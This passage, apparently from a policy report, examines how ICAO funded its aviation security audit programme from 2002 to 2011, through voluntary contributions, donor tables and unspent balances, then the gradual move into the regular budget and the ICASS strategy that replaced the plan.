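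The threat of disclosure seems to help. Between 2022 and 2024, states dealt with 17 preliminary concerns before ICAO posted them. Some would no doubt have acted anyway, because ICAO had just told them that passengers were at immediate risk, but the deadline gives them another reason to hurry.

### The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

A security audit report lists weak points at a named airport, which is the obvious argument for keeping it secret. A safety report may embarrass an aviation authority, but it is of little use to an attacker. ICAO still justifies confidentiality on the grounds that security information is especially sensitive. Its rules for handling reports were meant to prevent leaks that could compromise national security or harm travellers.

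Secrecy also makes it easier to get auditors into a country. A government that expects its neighbours to read the report has a reason to postpone the visit or show the team as little as possible. There is no good test of this for ICAO's audits, but TSA's experience supports it. TSA officials told GAO that foreign governments offended by the agency's descriptions of their airports might refuse to admit its inspectors. Some governments also feared that the inspectors were gathering intelligence. ICAO's teams included experts lent by other governments, so they may well have raised similar suspicions.

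The argument for disclosure starts from the principle, endorsed by ministers in 2002, that weak security anywhere threatens everyone. On that view, the government at a flight's destination has a legitimate interest in how the departure airport screens bags. The Council told the 2007 Assembly that states needed to know about unresolved concerns, and that the audits were meant to build mutual confidence. That confidence is hard to build if states cannot see each other's results.

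The lack of shared results also led to duplicate work. TSA assessed 128 foreign airports in US fiscal year 2005, using 86 of ICAO's 106 security standards and recommended practices. Belgian officials complained of visits from TSA, ICAO, the European Commission and the European Civil Aviation Conference within a short time, and German officials counted ten scheduled TSA visits in nine months. TSA said it might visit low-risk airports less often if it could read other inspectors' reports, but host governments would have to provide them.

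Disclosure would not have ended the overlap, though. TSA read US law as requiring its own inspectors to observe security at each airport, and it doubted the quality of other bodies' assessments. Governments also bargained over access. In January 2007 EU member states decided to withhold the Commission's airport results from TSA until the two sides had agreed on how to protect them and had observed each other's inspections. They also wanted results from American airports in return. If close allies insisted on such terms, governments that distrusted each other were unlikely to share many reports voluntarily, as ICAO had asked.

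A middle course between secrecy and full publication is to disclose that an airport's security falls short without listing the faults. Under US law, when the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that a foreign airport does not maintain effective security, the government can name it in the official gazette, at US airports and in the news media, and airlines must warn ticket buyers. The United States named Port-au-Prince and Bali this way in the mid-2000s. Even a name might interest an attacker, however, and the United States kept secret the names of airports that it had only warned privately. Under its 2010 procedure, ICAO is more cautious and informs governments but not passengers.

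Governments that paid for the first cycle, such as Canada and the United States, could find out how many audits ICAO had carried out, where its teams had been and which standards states most often failed to meet. Because each audit's findings were confidential, a donor could not see what ICAO had found at a particular airport unless the audited state agreed. Donors therefore had little evidence to defend their contributions at home or to decide which country most needed their help next.

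Giving donors special access to the results would probably have been worse. Every state had to accept an audit, but only some paid for the programme voluntarily. If donors had been allowed to read other countries' reports, poorer states could reasonably have seen the auditors as working for the donors. Under ICAO's rule, even a government that gave millions had no extra right to the results. The charts introduced later are open to every member on the same terms and at least let a donor see whether a country's overall scores are high or low.

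## What states were asked to pay and what they paid, 2002 to 2007

On 27 September 2002, about three months after the Council adopted the Plan of Action, ICAO sent its members a confidential letter suggesting how much each should give towards the plan for 2002 to 2004. Contributions were voluntary, and states could ignore the letter without penalty. From 2002 to 2006, states gave about 75 per cent of what ICAO asked for, including gifts that donors restricted to particular uses. Despite this shortfall, ICAO had millions of dollars unspent because it spent the money more slowly than it came in.

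### The suggested contribution

ICAO worked out each state's suggested contribution from the scale it uses to divide the regular budget:

suggested contribution = state's share on the scale × total requested

The total for the three years was $15.416 million. The 0.06 per cent share of one of the smallest payers came to about $9,250, and the United States' 25 per cent share came to $3,854,000.

ICAO divided the total into requests of $3.936 million for 2002, $5.240 million for 2003 and $6.240 million for 2004. A state at the minimum rate was asked for $2,362, then $3,144, then $3,744. Other states' shares could change from year to year. China's contribution would have been $192,700 over the three years at its 2002 share of 1.25 per cent, but ICAO suggested $216,360, presumably because China's share rose in 2003 or 2004.

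Using the existing scale avoided a new argument about who should pay how much, since states already used it for their compulsory dues. It also made ICAO's income depend on a few rich countries. By July 2004 ICAO had collected 70 per cent of the total suggested contributions. The United States had paid 95 per cent of its suggested contribution, which supplied about 24 of those 70 percentage points. A state at the minimum rate that paid in full supplied 0.06 of a point.

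ICAO set the total as if every state would pay in full. The formula had no provision for other states to make up for those that gave nothing, so every refusal left a gap in the plan's budget. ICAO sometimes wrote about the requests as though they were compulsory. In a paper for the 2007 Assembly, it called the suggested sums "payable by States" and the amount requested the "total assessment" (ICAO, 2007).

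### Receipts and spending year by year

The same paper gives the plan's accounts from its first year onward. Except for the amount requested, the 2007 figures are estimates ICAO made in mid-2007.

| US$ thousand | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested contributions | 3,936 | 5,240 | 6,240 | 5,200 | 5,300 | 5,350 |
| Unrestricted contributions | 3,337 | 2,000 | 3,381 | 3,432 | 2,612 | 3,210 |
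| Unrestricted, as share of request | 84.8% | 38.2% | 54.2% | 66.0% | 49.3% | 60.0% |
| Earmarked contributions | 474 | 2,039 | 620 | 708 | 956 | no estimate |
| All contributions, as share of request | 96.8% | 77.1% | 64.1% | 79.6% | 67.3% | |
| Interest and other income | 285 | 355 | 586 | 449 | 701 | no estimate |
| Transfers and adjustments | 0 | +1,123 | +36 | +15 | −403 | −595 |
| Spending | 1,049 | 2,514 | 4,348 | 4,739 | 4,162 | 5,115 |
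| Left in the fund on 31 December | 4,406 | 7,409 | 7,684 | 7,549 | 7,253 | 4,753 |

The plan also started 2002 with $1.36 million already in the fund.

In 2002, the first year, states gave 84.8 per cent of the amount requested in unrestricted money, the highest share of any year. They did so even though ICAO sent its letter with only three months of the year left. Governments had recently endorsed the plan at the Montreal conference, and some had pledged money there. But the figure probably overstates what they gave. States had not claimed $459,113 of the surplus credits that the Assembly offered them in October 2001, and ICAO appears to have counted this money as voluntary contributions, most likely for 2002. Without it, the figure would be about 73 per cent.

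In 2003 the unrestricted figure fell to 38.2 per cent. It rose or fell by 10 to 17 percentage points a year and never again came near its 2002 level. For comparison, states paid 94 per cent of their compulsory assessments for 2002 within the year, on the same scale. By 10 September 2004, late in the three-year period, ICAO had collected 71 per cent of the $15.416 million, counting earmarked gifts.

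### Earmarked gifts and help in kind

Much of the fall in 2003 occurred because governments earmarked more of their contributions. They earmarked $2.04 million that year, slightly more than they gave without restrictions. Delegates at the Montreal conference had asked donors to lift such restrictions. If earmarked money is included, ICAO received 77 per cent of what it requested in 2003, and the drop from 2002 was much smaller.

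The 2002 accounts show separate earmarked funds within the plan for France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. A government that earmarks its contribution can tell its parliament what the money bought. This may have mattered more than usual for security audits, because ICAO would not show donors the findings. Earmarked money was less useful to ICAO than unrestricted money, because ICAO could not move it to whichever project ran short.

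Some of the earmarked money also seems to have gone unspent. Earmarked gifts made up about 25 per cent of contributions from 2002 to 2006, but ICAO estimated that they paid for only about 15 per cent of spending. If that estimate applies to the whole period, ICAO received $4.8 million in earmarked gifts and used about $2.5 million. The other $2.3 million would be nearly a third of the balance at the end of 2006, and ICAO could spend it only as the donors specified.

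The table slightly understates what states gave, because it leaves out the experts and air fares they provided for training. ICAO again valued this help at $275,000 in 2002.

### Money from old debts and surpluses

By the end of July 2004, ICAO had also put $2.28 million of its own money into the plan, about 17 per cent of the $13.1 million raised by then. This included the $459,113 in unclaimed credits and the extra $770,000 that the Assembly had found for security in October 2001.

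The largest amount, $1,055,190, came from states' old debts. ICAO has an incentive scheme for members that are at least three years behind on their assessments. When such a state pays, ICAO keeps the money in a separate account instead of returning it to the regular budget, and may spend it on aviation security, unforeseen safety projects and efficiency improvements. That account held $3.6 million at the end of 2002. The Assembly authorised the transfer to the security plan at its 34th session, an extra meeting between the ordinary ones of 2001 and 2004.

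ICAO therefore had a second, smaller source of money for the plan that did not depend on new donations. But this money was no more regular than donations. The Assembly's $770,000 was a one-off, and nobody could predict when a state with large arrears would pay them.

### Who paid

ICAO's report to the 2004 Assembly listed every donor up to 31 July 2004, with the sum suggested and the sum given. The list names 53 of the 188 member states, and the totals include earmarked gifts.

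| | Suggested, 2002–2004, US$ | Given by 31 July 2004, US$ | Given as share of suggested | Share of all gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,854,000 | 3,660,745 | 95% | 33.8% |
| Japan | 2,213,661 | 1,606,640 | 73% | 14.8% |
| France | 820,160 | 1,300,800 | 159% | 12.0% |
| United Kingdom | 818,618 | 712,837 | 87% | 6.6% |
| Italy | 574,489 | 570,000 | 99% | 5.3% |
| Germany | 1,175,578 | 488,674 | 42% | 4.5% |
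| Netherlands | 299,003 | 414,883 | 139% | 3.8% |
| Canada | 348,728 | 298,893 | 86% | 2.8% |
| Australia | 252,362 | 255,000 | 101% | 2.4% |
| Republic of Korea | 340,346 | 253,000 | 74% | 2.3% |
| 43 other donors | 2,178,919 | 1,270,864 | 58% | 11.7% |
| 135 states that gave nothing | 2,540,136 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 15,416,000 | 10,832,336 | 70% | 100% |

Five countries gave about 72 per cent of the money. Under the regular budget's scale they would have paid 54 per cent, so voluntary funding made ICAO more dependent on its largest members. Most of the governments that promised money early kept their pledges. Dobie had reported an American pledge of $1.5 million for the first year, and the United States gave $3.66 million in less than three years. Canada offered $220,000 at the conference and had given $314,564 by September 2004.

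The 135 states that gave nothing account for only part of the shortfall. If they had all paid in full, ICAO would still have collected only 87 per cent of the total, because some donors paid less than it suggested. Germany fell short by $687,000 and Japan by $607,000, together about half of what the formula suggested for the 135 non-donors. France made up some of this by giving $481,000 more than its suggested sum. France and the Netherlands were the two large donors that gave well over the suggested amount. Both had earmarked funds at ICAO, so some of the money they gave may have come with conditions.

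The list also shows why ICAO could not use one year's donation to predict the next. Bulgaria, Estonia, Monaco, Tanzania and Uganda had each given $2,362, the minimum request for 2002. Austria, Ireland, Portugal and Turkey had each given 26 per cent of their three-year sums, the same share as the first year's request. These nine governments apparently paid the first instalment and then stopped. Cyprus had paid for 2002 and 2003, Malta only for 2003, and the Maldives for 2003 and 2004 but not 2002.

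Poverty doesn't explain much of the pattern of contributions, although ICAO wrote in 2007 that not all states had "been able" to contribute. Ghana, Lebanon and Togo paid their suggested sums in full and Haiti paid 94 per cent, while Brazil, India, Russia and Spain were not on the list of contributors. The suggested sum for a state at the minimum rate was about $3,000 a year, a tenth of its compulsory dues. A more likely explanation is that governments pay compulsory contributions routinely, whereas somebody has to decide to make a voluntary one and defend it against other uses of the money. A government that gave nothing faced no penalty. ICAO was to audit a state's airports whether or not it gave, and Uganda, the first state audited, had given $2,362.

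Twenty-one states gave at the minimum rate. Their contributions came to $158,000, or 1.5 per cent of the total, and made little difference to the plan. They mattered more as evidence that countries of every size accepted the programme. ICAO had relatively little such evidence, because most of its poorer members gave nothing.

### Why so much of the money was unspent

By the end of 2003, states had given $7.85 million of the $9.18 million that ICAO had requested for the first two years. ICAO had spent only $3.56 million and, with the opening balance, interest and transfers, had $7.41 million in hand. This was a large balance for the security plan and would have covered 20 months at ICAO's 2004 rate of spending on it. It was small beside the regular budget, from which ICAO spent $60.4 million in 2004, according to its *Financial Statements and Report of the External Auditor*.

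ICAO's *Faits nouveaux intervenus dans le programme de sûreté de l'aviation* (2007), a progress report in French, explains that most of the savings came in the first two years because the money arrived before ICAO had developed and launched the programme. After that, some projects started late and ICAO needed time to recruit experts. It had still carried out all its planned audit work.

ICAO's staffing figures support this account. The administration expected to handle recruitment and other personnel matters for 27 professional staff under the plan: five in 2002, seven in 2003 and 15 in 2004. Most of the project's budget was for salaries, which ICAO couldn't spend until the staff arrived. The audit unit still lacked its four permanent team leaders in August 2003 and hired four people on temporary contracts to keep that year's audits on schedule.

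Uncertain funding seems to have made the delays worse. In 2004 ICAO blamed the plan's early problems on slow recruitment and "initial concerns over funding". The clearest example is the regional officers, specialists ICAO wanted to post to its offices around the world to help states improve their security. In October 2002 the Council decided that voluntary contributions should pay for these posts. According to ICAO, the Secretary General could begin looking for candidates at once but would appoint them only when the funds had come in. ICAO spent nothing on the regional officers in 2002 and $27,547 in 2003, out of a first budget of $1.93 million. By mid-2004 it had appointed officers in Bangkok, Cairo and Mexico City, although the Council had wanted experts in five regions.

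ICAO began 2003 with $4.4 million, more than twice the regional officers' budget for all three years, so lack of cash can't have been the immediate obstacle. But an experienced official will rarely leave a government job for a post that may disappear if donations fall the next year. ICAO also had to keep some money for the audits, which it was committed to continue until it had visited every member. Nine donors had stopped after one payment, so holding a reserve was reasonable.

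It is hard to tell how much of the $7.4 million was a deliberate reserve. Some was earmarked, and much was for projects that had not started. Even with assured funding, ICAO would have needed a year or so to write manuals, train auditors and hire staff. But it could have offered permanent posts from the beginning and spent the money it had without worrying whether more would come.

ICAO also overestimated its own spending for 2004. As late as September of that year, it forecast that the plan would cost $7.12 million in 2004 and that $4.2 million would remain at the end of December. It spent $4.35 million and ended the year with $7.68 million.

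### Audits first, other projects later

The shortage of staff and the uncertainty about money affected some of the 13 projects more than others. ICAO gave the audits priority when it allocated funds. The table below shows actual spending for 2002 and 2003 and, for 2004, the forecast that turned out much too high.

| Project, US$ thousand | First budget, 2002–2004 | Spent, 2002–2003 | Forecast, 2004 | Spent and forecast, as share of first budget |
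|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security material | 1,241 | 504 | 350 | 69% |
| 2. Training and auditor certification | 847 | 303 | 470 | 91% |
| 3. Security audits | 4,169 | 1,564 | 2,744 | 103% |
| 4. Assistance and follow-up | 2,707 | 598 | 1,200 | 66% |
| 5. Seminars and exercises | 698 | 144 | 280 | 61% |
| 6. Training centres | 1,193 | 21 | 200 | 19% |
| 7. Regional officers | 1,929 | 28 | 1,200 | 64% |
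| 8. Other security needs | 1,126 | 119 | 150 | 24% |
| 9. Facilitation | 386 | 88 | 118 | 53% |
| 10. Other air transport work | 383 | 0 | 85 | 22% |
| 11. Air navigation | 1,418 | 20 | 125 | 10% |
| 12. Legal work | 249 | 15 | 5 | 8% |
| 13. Administration and finance | 770 | 158 | 193 | 46% |
| Total | 17,116 | 3,563 | 7,120 | 62% |

The audits had 24 per cent of the first budget but accounted for 44 per cent of what ICAO spent in 2002 and 2003. ICAO expected them to use slightly more than their original allocation by the end of 2004, while the other 12 projects together would use about half of theirs. ICAO spent $4.35 million in total in 2004, so if the audits cost as much as forecast, $1.6 million was left for everything else instead of the expected $4.4 million.

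Part of the difference arose because ICAO could not help a state correct its faults until an audit had found them. But assistance also fell well behind schedule. In August 2003 ICAO expected to carry out 15 to 20 assistance missions that year and 30 to 50 in 2004. By the late summer of 2004 it had completed five missions in states it had audited and 16 other missions. It had also postponed a study of how much money states would need to fix their shortcomings, because it did not yet have enough audit results.

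ICAO made progress on some projects despite spending little on them. It finished the legal study after spending only a small part of the $249,000 set aside. It paid for some of the administrative work from its regular budget. The training centres had received almost nothing from the plan by the end of 2003, but they increasingly covered their own costs by charging for courses. ICAO also approved three new training facilities, in Auckland, Buenos Aires and Johannesburg. In air navigation, it amended the security rules in two annexes but made less progress on the guidance meant to help states apply them.

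Putting audits first was sensible for an organization that did not know how much money it would have. The ministers had called for an audit of every member, and a half-finished round would have treated states unequally. But putting audits first also meant that in the early years ICAO was better at finding faults than at helping governments correct them. This mattered most to poorer states, which were least able to pay for the corrections themselves.

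ICAO kept the same priorities in its plan for 2005 to 2007. It proposed to spend $8.5 million of voluntary contributions on audits, about twice the first budget, to pay for 40 a year. It cut the money for six other projects, including training, assistance and the training centres, from $7.8 million to $6.4 million and merged it into a single allocation. It said it would divide this money according to what the audits found.

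### Smaller gifts and a falling balance, 2005 to 2007

The Council had decided that the regular budget could not cover another $3 million of security work, so ICAO went back to donors for most of the plan's costs. In September 2004 ICAO estimated that it needed $20.05 million in voluntary contributions for 2005 to 2007. It subtracted the $4.2 million it expected to have left over and proposed to ask states for the remaining $15.9 million, using the same formula. That October, the Assembly unanimously endorsed the need for $20 million and urged all states to contribute.

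When ICAO first wrote to states about the new period, on 29 December 2004, it said it would review the actual balance in early 2005 and tell them the result. The balance was $3.5 million higher than ICAO had predicted in September. By its own method, ICAO could have cut its three-year request to about $12.4 million, but it asked for $15.85 million, only $50,000 less than it had first proposed. It may have kept the figure high because it knew that many states would not pay. Still, a finance ministry that looked at the accounts would have seen that ICAO was asking for $5.2 million while it had $7.7 million in the bank, and could reasonably have decided that paying was not urgent.

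In 2004 ICAO also asked governments to pledge their donations for all three years in advance and to pay early in each year, so that it could plan its work and hire staff. The draft resolution in ICAO's *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 15* (2007) repeated this request, which suggests that too few governments had complied.

States gave $7.7 million in 2005 and 2006, including earmarked contributions, or 73 per cent of what ICAO had requested for the two years. Spending exceeded contributions in both years, but the balance fell only slightly. One reason was that ICAO had begun to move some of the plan's costs to the regular budget, which saved the voluntary fund $1.1 million in 2006 and $1.5 million in 2007. In return, the fund transferred $530,000 to the regular budget in each of those years, which reduced the net saving to about $0.6 million in 2006 and $1 million in 2007.

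In 2007 ICAO expected the balance to drop by $2.5 million, to $4.75 million, assuming that governments gave $3.21 million by December. That was 60 per cent of what it had requested, roughly the average for the two previous years. By June it had received less than $526,000, under 10 per cent of the request. In September it told the Assembly's Executive Committee that it had collected 32 per cent and needed at least 65 per cent to meet its forecast. Even to reach 60 per cent, it would have to raise about $1.5 million in the last three months of the year, nearly as much as it had received in the first nine.

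## Moving the audits into the regular budget, 2004 to 2011

In 2002 the ministers in Montreal wanted ICAO to include the security audits in its regular budget "as soon as possible", but ICAO did not finish doing so until 2011. It moved the cost in three steps, one with each three-year budget, while several governments tried to hold down the total.

| | 2005–2007 | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
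| Whole regular budget | About US$197 million | US$213.5 million, adopted as C$245.5 million | C$273.1 million |
| Regular money for the security plan | US$2.2 million | US$8.6 million | Remaining C$5.7 million added |
| Voluntary money needed | US$20.1 million | US$9.3 million | C$4.8 million, for additional work |
| Regular budget's share of the cost | 10% | 48% | All core work |

ICAO changed its regular budget from US to Canadian dollars in 2008, at a rate of C$1.15 to the US dollar, so amounts in the first and last columns are not directly comparable.

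### The first step, 2004

ICAO told the 2004 Assembly that the regular budget would contribute US$2.17 million to the Plan of Action over the next three years, about as much as in the previous three. ICAO needed about nine times that amount from donors. The Council had considered adding US$3 million from the regular budget but decided this was not feasible.

US$3 million was a small sum even for ICAO. A state paying the minimum rate would have contributed about US$600 a year. ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2008* (2007) gives US$197 million as the total for zero growth in cash terms, so the 2005 to 2007 budget must have been about that size. The extra security money would have added 1.5 per cent to it.

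The regular budget had grown by about 13 per cent from the US$174.8 million approved for 2002 to 2004, but this did not necessarily give ICAO more money for new work. Nearly three-quarters of its spending depended directly or indirectly on the Canadian dollar and other currencies, so when the US dollar weakened, ICAO needed more US dollars to run the same offices. This may be part of what the Council meant by "the present budgetary circumstances".

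In Resolution A35-10 the Assembly told the Council to eventually move the cost into the regular budget, but set no date. The Council's draft had the word "progressively". The final text, as ICAO quoted it three years later, had "progressively, and as soon as possible", so some delegates had apparently wanted more urgency. Under the draft, the Secretary General was also to make specific proposals for the 2008 to 2010 budget. ICAO made a modest start before then, moving some of the plan's costs in 2006 and 2007.

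### Half the plan under a spending cap

The Council began discussing the next budget in February 2006, and the security plan was one of the first subjects it took up. A year later the Secretary General proposed a total of US$236.0 million. The Council's Finance Committee asked for two cheaper versions. The first, US$197.0 million, was zero nominal growth in US dollars. The second, US$213.5 million, also counted as zero growth, assuming states would pay partly in US and partly in Canadian dollars. This version included some allowance for exchange rates but none for new programmes.

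The Council chose a cap of US$213.5 million and told the Secretariat to absorb inflation within it. ICAO explained that a number of states, which it did not name, faced "objective constraints" and could not support more than zero nominal growth. When the Assembly debated the budget in September 2007, one delegation said that its government applied zero nominal growth to all United Nations agencies, but that it did not want to upset the compromise.

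A government could have held such a policy without opposing security audits. A general rule saves it from arguing over each agency's case and keeps an increase for one agency from becoming a precedent for the others. The government could also give money voluntarily for security without breaking the rule, because voluntary contributions do not raise the starting point for the next budget. This may help explain why governments that supported the audits were still reluctant to pay for them through assessments.

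The Council wanted at least half of the security plan's US$17.9 million to come from the regular budget. The Secretariat found US$8.6 million, or 47.9 per cent. That was less than US$0.4 million short of the target, which suggests that the Secretariat had little money to spare. Council members accepted the lower figure as the most the cap would allow.

The transfer was gradual even within the three years. ICAO planned to raise regular-budget spending on the security audits from C$2.3 million in 2008 to C$3.6 million in 2009 and C$4.8 million in 2010. It expected the voluntary contributions needed for the plan to fall from US$4.1 million in the first year to US$2.0 million in the last.

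This still left US$9.3 million to find over the whole period. ICAO expected to have US$4.7 million left over from 2007 and proposed a single appeal in 2008 for the other US$4.6 million. The suggested contributions ranged from US$2,760 for the smallest payers to US$1.15 million for the United States. ICAO wanted to send the appeal in the same letter as the request for compulsory contributions, and the Council's draft resolution urged states to pay "preferably as part of their 2008 assessment". This was sensible, because a finance ministry that received both requests together might pay both.

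The money still came in slowly. According to accounts ICAO presented in 2010, its security funds received C$1.9 million in 2008 and C$3.6 million in 2009, including earmarked gifts. The total for both years was about what ICAO had hoped to raise in 2008 alone, C$5.3 million. However, the shortfall it had warned about did not occur. In June 2010 it expected to end the year with C$2.56 million of the plan's money unspent. It now listed Spain, which had given nothing by mid-2004, among its major contributors.

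### The change to Canadian dollars

ICAO had always budgeted in US dollars, although much of its spending was in Montreal. When the Canadian dollar rose, the approved budget bought less. If ICAO budgeted in Canadian dollars and paid its headquarters professionals in the same currency, it could plan without guessing the exchange rate three years ahead. Some Council members supported the change in principle but needed more information to convince their governments.

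The change also makes it harder to say how much the regular budget grew. In US dollars, the total rose by about 8 per cent, from US$197.0 million to US$213.5 million. States' assessments rose by about 10 per cent, from roughly US$180 million to US$198 million at the budget's own exchange rate, even though the Council regarded the budget as zero-growth.

The voluntary funds still carried currency risk, presumably because ICAO held part of the money in US dollars. They gained C$1.2 million from exchange rate changes in 2008 and lost C$1.1 million in 2009, a loss equal to 30 per cent of what donors gave that year.

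### What ICAO cut to make room

ICAO added 28 security posts to the regular budget for 2008 to 2010 while reducing its total number of posts by 110, or 18 per cent.

| Regular budget posts | 2007 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security audits | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| Regional offices and other programmes | 150 | 151 | +1 |
| General policy and legal work | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Air transport | 51 | 49 | −2 |
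| Finance, evaluation and internal audit | 36 | 25 | −11 |
| Air navigation | 90 | 74 | −16 |
| Administrative support | 251 | 150 | −101 |
| Total | 613 | 503 | −110 |

ICAO moved 52 of the 110 posts to a separate fund for activities that it expected to pay for themselves, such as printing. It eliminated others, mainly those of translators and clerical staff. The language and publications branch lost 68 posts, including 24 in the printing section, which moved to the new fund. Air navigation, which includes much of ICAO's technical work on safety, lost 13 clerical and three professional posts.

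Most of the audit branch's 21 new security posts were probably existing jobs. In 2004 ICAO had planned to pay 16 audit staff from voluntary contributions over the following three years. Moving these jobs to the regular budget meant that their salaries no longer depended on the next appeal for contributions, though it added few auditors. This was a gain because uncertain funding had made it harder for ICAO to recruit for the plan in its early years.

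The security plan added C$9.9 million to the regular budget. ICAO also added about C$20 million for other items, including outsourcing, computer systems and payments to departing staff. To offset these additions, it found about C$52 million in savings and transfers. It would therefore have had to make large cuts to stay under the cap even if donors had paid for the whole security plan. The new self-financing fund was expected to contribute C$12.3 million to the regular budget, more than the C$9.9 million added for security.

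ICAO warned that it could not carry out its full business plan with the money available. It expected the shortfall to affect the translation of safety audit reports, and thought it might have to carry out fewer safety audits and hold fewer training courses. It also saw a risk to its work to protect the radio frequencies that aircraft use. These were forecasts, and managers have an obvious reason to stress the harm that cuts will do. Still, ICAO was making room for security audits while warning that it might have to cut back its safety audits, which were also compulsory.

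The cuts to translation met the most open resistance. Two delegations told the Assembly's budget working group that ICAO would be less able to publish documents in all its languages. Some Council members had already questioned the quality, speed and confidentiality of contracted work. The Council still set a goal of outsourcing up to 60 per cent of translation. Translation delays can leave officials who do not work in English waiting for the standards their airports have to meet.

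### Audits before assistance

ICAO did not divide the regular money evenly across the security plan. The breakdown that ICAO gave the 2007 Assembly allows a comparison between the units:

| US$ thousand, 2008–2010 | Regular budget | Voluntary money | Total | Regular share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit section | 5,205 | 2,637 | 7,842 | 66% |
| Office of the head of assistance | 623 | 867 | 1,490 | 42% |
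| Office of the head of audits | 850 | 1,289 | 2,139 | 40% |
| Audit coordination and reporting | 796 | 1,359 | 2,155 | 37% |
| Standards and guidance material | 328 | 620 | 948 | 35% |
| Regional security officers | 477 | 918 | 1,395 | 34% |
| Security Section (assistance) | 292 | 1,635 | 1,927 | 15% |
| Total | 8,571 | 9,325 | 17,896 | 48% |

The audit section received 61 per cent of the regular money for the plan. With its full budget, ICAO intended to carry out about 30 new audits and 40 follow-up visits a year. The Security Section, until recently called the Coordinated Assistance and Development Section, helped states correct the faults that auditors found and received 3 per cent of the regular money.

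The difference was greatest for travel. The regular budget covered 79 per cent of the audit section's staff costs and 53 per cent of its missions, but only 55 per cent of the Security Section's staff costs and none of its missions. ICAO could thus be sure of having some assistance officers in Montreal, but it needed donors' money to send them on missions.

The contrast is smaller if the managers' offices and the audit coordination unit are included. On that measure, the regular budget covered 56 per cent of the cost of auditing and 27 per cent of the cost of assistance. Both measures show that ICAO moved the audits into the regular budget before assistance.

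European states favoured this kind of division, with regular funding for the security programme and voluntary money kept for assistance projects. This makes sense because ICAO could not easily leave a compulsory round of audits half finished if donations ran out, whereas assistance goes only to some states, and ICAO can do more or less of it as money allows.

The arrangement was less favourable to poorer states. They had to undergo the audit and promise to correct their faults, while the help they might need to do so still depended on other governments' generosity. Some of that help, such as a training programme or a new national inspectorate, takes years and can fail if the money stops after the first visit, so it needs predictable funding almost as much as an audit does.

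### The last step, 2010

In 2007, in its draft of what became Resolution A36-18, the Council asked for proposals to bring the whole plan into the 2011 to 2013 budget. By 2010 ICAO was citing Resolutions A36-18 and A36-20 as the basis for completing the move.

Governments were still dealing with the effects of the financial crisis when the Secretary General first offered the Council a range from C$245.5 million, which again meant zero nominal growth, to C$293.9 million. The Council then considered three more detailed versions. According to ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2011* (2010), the Council decided that C$256.2 million would mean substantial programme cuts and forced redundancies, and that C$295.9 million was unrealistic in the economic climate. It settled on C$273.1 million.

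This was 11.2 per cent more than the previous budget, but ICAO described it as "no real growth". About C$25 million in voluntary contributions had supplemented the regular budget in 2008 to 2010, and the new budget took over activities that this money had supported. If the C$25 million is added to the old budget, the increase is only about 1 per cent. This is a fair comparison of ICAO's spending, but some of the C$25 million may not have been voluntary contributions, because one of the extra funds, for languages, came largely from earlier surpluses and sales income.

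States' compulsory assessments rose by C$27.6 million, or 12 per cent, so a finance ministry would have seen the matter differently. A government that had made large voluntary contributions could stop making them and use the money to pay its higher assessment, but one that had never contributed, like most members in the plan's early years, now had to pay its share for the first time.

Security was a modest part of the increase. ICAO needed C$5.7 million to take over the rest of the plan, although it had left almost C$10.7 million, at the budget exchange rate, to voluntary funding in 2008 to 2010. The gradual transfer within those three years explains most of the difference. By 2010 the voluntary fund was paying for only about C$1.8 million of work a year, equivalent to C$5.3 million over three years. The audit section accounted for 3.5 per cent of the fund's expected spending that year and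 assistance for half, so ICAO had almost finished moving the audits before the last step formally began.

The security plan brought eight more posts into the regular budget, and this time the total number of posts grew, from 506 to 528. Other work that had relied on extra money was also competing for regular budget funds, including C$8.6 million for the environment and languages. To limit the budget, ICAO planned to save C$9.0 million by leaving some posts vacant, and it raised the minimum travel time for business class from seven hours to nine. The Council also wanted an immediate freeze on staff numbers and preferably a reduction over the three years.

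In the new three-year budget, ICAO allocated C$10.3 million to security audits, or about C$3.4 million a year, and C$4.5 million to security assistance. These amounts cannot be compared with those for 2008 to 2010, even though both are in Canadian dollars, because ICAO had changed how it divided overheads among its programmes.

ICAO also lost a reserve that had helped the security plan in its early years. This account, which held states' late payments of old debts, still had C$2.2 million, which the Council assigned to aviation safety in Africa. The Council wanted to keep some voluntary contributions, which it thought useful for urgent needs in particular states and for new programmes that arose between budgets. It asked the Secretary General for a consistent policy on accepting and spending them.

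### A new strategy with more emphasis on assistance

The Plan of Action and its separate budget ended together. The ICAO Comprehensive Aviation Security Strategy (ICASS), which covered 2011 to 2016, replaced the plan. The Council told the 2010 Assembly that ICAO had carried out the main parts of the plan and that the audits had helped to improve security worldwide. The Council now wanted to do more to help states correct the faults that auditors had found.

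ICASS had seven areas of work. ICAO was to respond to new threats, such as cyber attacks, and promote better security methods. It was also to help governments share information about threats, train staff to take security seriously, and persuade senior officials to keep it a priority. States were also to recognise one another's security checks, so that passengers changing planes would not be screened twice, but such recognition had made little progress outside Europe.

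Most of the assistance fell under the remaining area, compliance and oversight. ICAO planned to concentrate on about 30 to 40 states that had unresolved significant security concerns or had come before its Audit Results Review Board. It would send senior officials and regional teams of experts, train the teams, and return later to check progress.

The regular budget covered the strategy's core work. ICAO sought C$4.77 million in voluntary contributions for additional work from 2011 to 2013. None of this was for the audits. Assistance accounted for C$4.17 million, with C$1.26 million for three staff and C$2.91 million for other costs. The remaining C$0.6 million was for an official to follow research on security technology and encourage common equipment standards.

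If ICAO received the full amount, the regular budget would cover about half of its spending on security assistance, a much larger share than in 2008 to 2010. But ICAO still depended on donors for much of the work that the new strategy was supposed to emphasise. Canada had already provided C$1.5 million, and the Council proposed to add the C$2.56 million that ICAO expected to have left from the old plan. If these were separate sums, they would cover about 85 per cent of the request.

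## Voluntary money since 2011

From 2011 the regular budget paid for the core of ICAO's security work, including the audits. Donors mostly paid to help states correct the faults that auditors had found. But the audits continued to use some outside help, and ICAO (2025) told the Assembly that over time its safety and security audit programmes had become "more dependent" on voluntary money and lent staff.

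### What donors paid for under the new strategy

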